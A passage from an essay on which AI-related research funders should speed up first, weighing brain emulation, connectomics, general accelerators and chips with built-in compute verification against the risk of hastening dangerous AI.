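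Amodei also argues that Bostrom may have underestimated the dangers that come before AI. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but see no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so some step towards becoming one must be extremely unlikely. If that step lies ahead of us, something probably destroys civilisations like ours. That is unlikely to be an AI that colonises space, because we would see the results. This is weak evidence for developing AI sooner, since the unlikely step could be the origin of life, which is already behind us, and an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

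Efficient hardware needs less electricity for the same work, and lower prices let universities and poorer countries run experiments that only large companies can afford now. But a data centre short of electricity will probably use efficient chips to do more computing rather than to cut its consumption. A funder who mainly wants to save energy or widen access could support chips for phones and sensors, which do little to make large training runs cheaper.

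### Brain emulation and technology coupling

Whole brain emulation is a hard case because it might protect people from other AI or make that AI arrive sooner. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list three capabilities it needs: recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and emulating the brain on a computer.

Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulations over other AI: people have a better idea of what a human mind can do, an emulation might inherit human values, and the transition might be slower. He had doubts about all three. Nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, human values are often not very nice, and it is unclear why the transition would be slower. Copying a person's values might also require a more exact emulation than copying their useful skills.

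If emulations come first, they might later build other kinds of AI, so the world would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it comes first. If emulations carry a 10% risk and AI built with their help carries 15%, the combined risk is 23.5%, so developing emulations first is safer. If their help only lowers the risk from AI to 25%, the combined risk is 32.5%, so developing AI first is safer.

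Research on brain emulation may also produce brain-inspired AI first, because researchers who understood part of the brain could use its methods in an AI that was not a copy of any person. This is an example of technology coupling, in which work on one technology makes another more likely or brings it sooner.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations will come long before complete ones, because some features of the brain are much harder to measure than others. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would help AI developers without producing a trustworthy emulated person. Researchers could fill the gaps with machine learning, but this would add abilities that did not come from a human brain. Some supporters of emulation want its results to spread. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes emulations as a tool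 for studying how nature solves computing problems so that people can use those solutions elsewhere.

With coupling, a programme needs a higher chance of success to lower the expected risk. Suppose success leads to the 23.5% risk in the example, while failure brings brain-inspired AI sooner and raises the risk from 30% to 33%. The programme then needs a chance of success above about 32%.

A chance that high looks implausible at present. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes an estimate by Max Schons, one of the researchers behind the 2025 review of the field, that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. Schons adds that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The first emulations would probably have fixed connections between neurons, so they could not form lasting memories. Running one would take the equivalent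 of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. Cheaper hardware would reduce that cost, but AI developers could use the same hardware immediately.

The same post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, which suggests that the two are weakly linked. But the estimate assumes that neuroscience contributes little to AI, and it comes from an appendix that the author says Claude mostly wrote. If Byrnes is right that the brain's learning algorithm could lead quickly to superintelligence, a single discovery in neuroscience could speed up AI far more than the field's past contributions suggest.

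The field is also easy to influence. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), everyone in the world who focuses specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. A large grant could therefore greatly speed up the field. In *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours doubts that this would be good overall and is more confident in the value of research on governing the technology.

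### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Byrnes wants the brain's learning algorithm to remain undiscovered as long as possible, yet he supports funding for connectomics, which maps the connections between neurons. He thinks the cortex and several other regions run the learning algorithms that make people intelligent. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion and friendship. He wants scientists to understand these drives first, so that anyone who later builds a brain-like AI knows how to make it care about people. He thinks neuroscience is working in the wrong order, because nearly all its best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

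Byrnes expects wiring diagrams of the brain to help scientists understand its drives more than its learning algorithm. Connections in the cortex mostly store what a brain has learned, much like the weights in a trained neural network, and reveal little about how it learned. A wiring diagram would be much more informative for the hypothalamus and brainstem because they contain hundreds of specialised circuits, though scientists would still have to work out what each circuit does.

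In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government pay for brain maps of five small mammals, chosen for their different social instincts. They hope developers could build similar social circuits into AI models. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, says a map that once looked likely to cost $1 billion could soon cost closer to $30 million.

The maps would cover the whole brain and be open to everyone, including people who want to use the cortex as a guide to more capable AI. Developers might train neural networks on the data without understanding it. A programme limited to the hypothalamus and brainstem would fit Byrnes's argument better but would be less useful for emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts, very tentatively, that connectomics may be an exception to its conclusion.

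Byrnes has said it is not crazy to hope for complete maps of human brains in the 2030s. If language models lead to advanced AI in 2028, maps of people's social instincts will come too late to influence its design. The case for mapping is much stronger if language models stall, as Byrnes expects.

### Whether neglected fields catch up

In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), Jeff Kaufman reports an objection from a researcher at a leading industrial laboratory, who thought hardware and data set the pace of machine learning almost entirely. The researcher believed that scientists in the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have reached roughly the AI of 2017 within ten to twenty years. On this view, easy discoveries accumulate in a neglected field and researchers make them quickly once hardware improves, so funding a protective field early would make little difference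 a few years later.

The research production function supports part of this objection. If a lead in AI safety research halved every three years, as in *GATE*, the lead from a one-time grant in 2026 would shrink to an eighth of its original size by 2035.

Kaufman replied that the answer depends on how many of the best research directions people already pursue. A neglected direction will soon attract attention if people pursue nearly all the others, but it could remain neglected for decades if they pursue only a few. Commercial incentives also matter, because faster hardware makes safety research cheaper but doesn't give companies a reason to do it.

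The researcher's own example also shows that money can change timing. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading Go players, arrived years earlier than people had expected because a company used far more engineers and hardware than universities had. The researcher thought academics would probably have needed nearly ten years. He or she also thought AlphaGo could not have arrived any earlier than it did, because the hardware did not exist.

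Catching up takes time, so the objection is weakest if advanced AI is close. A grant for safety research that can run on existing chips could still help before 2028.

### Spillovers and fixed paths

Research often has uses its funder did not intend, as with the NIH grants that led to patents for diseases other than the ones they were meant to address. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* claims that AI safety research has accelerated AI, because researchers cannot learn to control advanced systems without learning more about how they work. Keeping results secret would limit this effect but would also cut researchers off from people who could correct their mistakes.

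Slowing a dangerous technology can also delay some of the work meant to protect against it. For example, researchers cannot fully test a method for controlling superintelligent AI until such an AI exists. A funder therefore has to compare how much a grant speeds up the dangerous technology with how much it speeds up the protective one. A project with some harmful spillovers can still be worth funding if it speeds up the protective technology more.

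A technology that protects against one weapon may leave an attacker free to use another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of relying on defensive technology, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Better vaccines, for example, would not stop an attack on the electricity grid. They would still be worth having, but a funder shouldn't treat them as a reason to speed up AI.

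Even if technology follows a largely fixed path, the timing and order of discoveries can vary. The broader objection that the path is fixed rests on two observations: later discoveries depend on earlier ones, and several teams often approach the same result at once, as they did with EUV lithography. But neural networks had to wait for chips that companies developed for games, an example of the hardware lottery. The order is hardest to change when one technology depends on the other. A tool for monitoring chips does not require a faster chip, so a funder can choose which to support first.

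### Applying the test to computing grants

Computing grants that employ similar engineers can have very different effects on the order of technologies.

| Grant | Possible protection | Possible effect on dangerous AI | Other likely funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| General accelerator | Cheaper safety experiments | Makes training cheaper for every developer | Chip makers and investors |
| Chip with built-in verification | Easier monitoring of agreements | Small, unless the chip is also faster | Few, unless governments require it |
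| Hardware for checking or interpreting models | Better evidence of what a model is doing | Large if it also makes training cheaper | Some AI companies |

A general accelerator is the hardest technology to justify on safety grounds. If it makes all computing ten times cheaper, safety researchers can run ten times as many experiments for the same money, but other developers can also do ten times as much training. Safety research that depends on careful interpretation would benefit less than training would.

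A chip with built-in verification could keep a tamper-resistant record of how much computation it had done. Inspectors could compare these records with an agreed limit without seeing the company's AI model. In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring lets two rival countries cooperate for longer. Chip makers have little reason to develop such features while customers do not ask for them, so a grant could make a big difference. The same records could help a government spy on companies or political opponents, so engineers would need to limit what inspectors could see.

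Verification could spread quickly once it is ready. If developers' compute keeps growing fivefold a year and every new chip supports verification, those chips would supply 80% of developers' compute after one year and 96% after two. If compute doubled each year instead, the shares would be 50% and 75%. Analog and photonic chips may need different verification methods because there is no agreed way to count their operations. Developing those methods before the chips reach the market would avoid a gap in monitoring.

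Hardware for interpreting models is harder to judge. To see how a model reaches an answer, researchers usually have to run it and record its internal signals, so hardware that speeds up this work may also speed up ordinary AI. A device that made recording and analysing those signals ten times cheaper without reducing the cost of training would pass the test, but one that cut both costs tenfold would be a general accelerator. A grant for time on existing chips would probably help most safety researchers sooner than new hardware would.

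ARIA supports both sides of this problem. In one newsletter, it announced a research area on verifying the safety of advanced AI and a plan to cut the cost of AI hardware a thousandfold. ARIA looks for potentially important, under-explored areas where new talent, resources or ideas could change what is possible. These criteria favour additional work, but they do not cover which result should come first.

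Funding both technologies can still help the protective one more, even with equal grants. The hypothetical $50 million-a-year programme saved far more time in a small field than in a billion-dollar one. If safety verification resembles the small field and AI hardware the large one, equal grants would speed up the safety work by nearly three years more than the hardware. This advantage would be smaller if AI companies later funded the same safety work themselves. It would also shrink if better verification persuaded hospitals or power companies to buy AI they would otherwise have distrusted, because the extra revenue could pay for larger models.

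ARIA could improve the balance by using its test racks to develop verification for new chips before they go on sale. The same hardware experts could do this work, and chip makers would receive the verification designs early enough to change their products.
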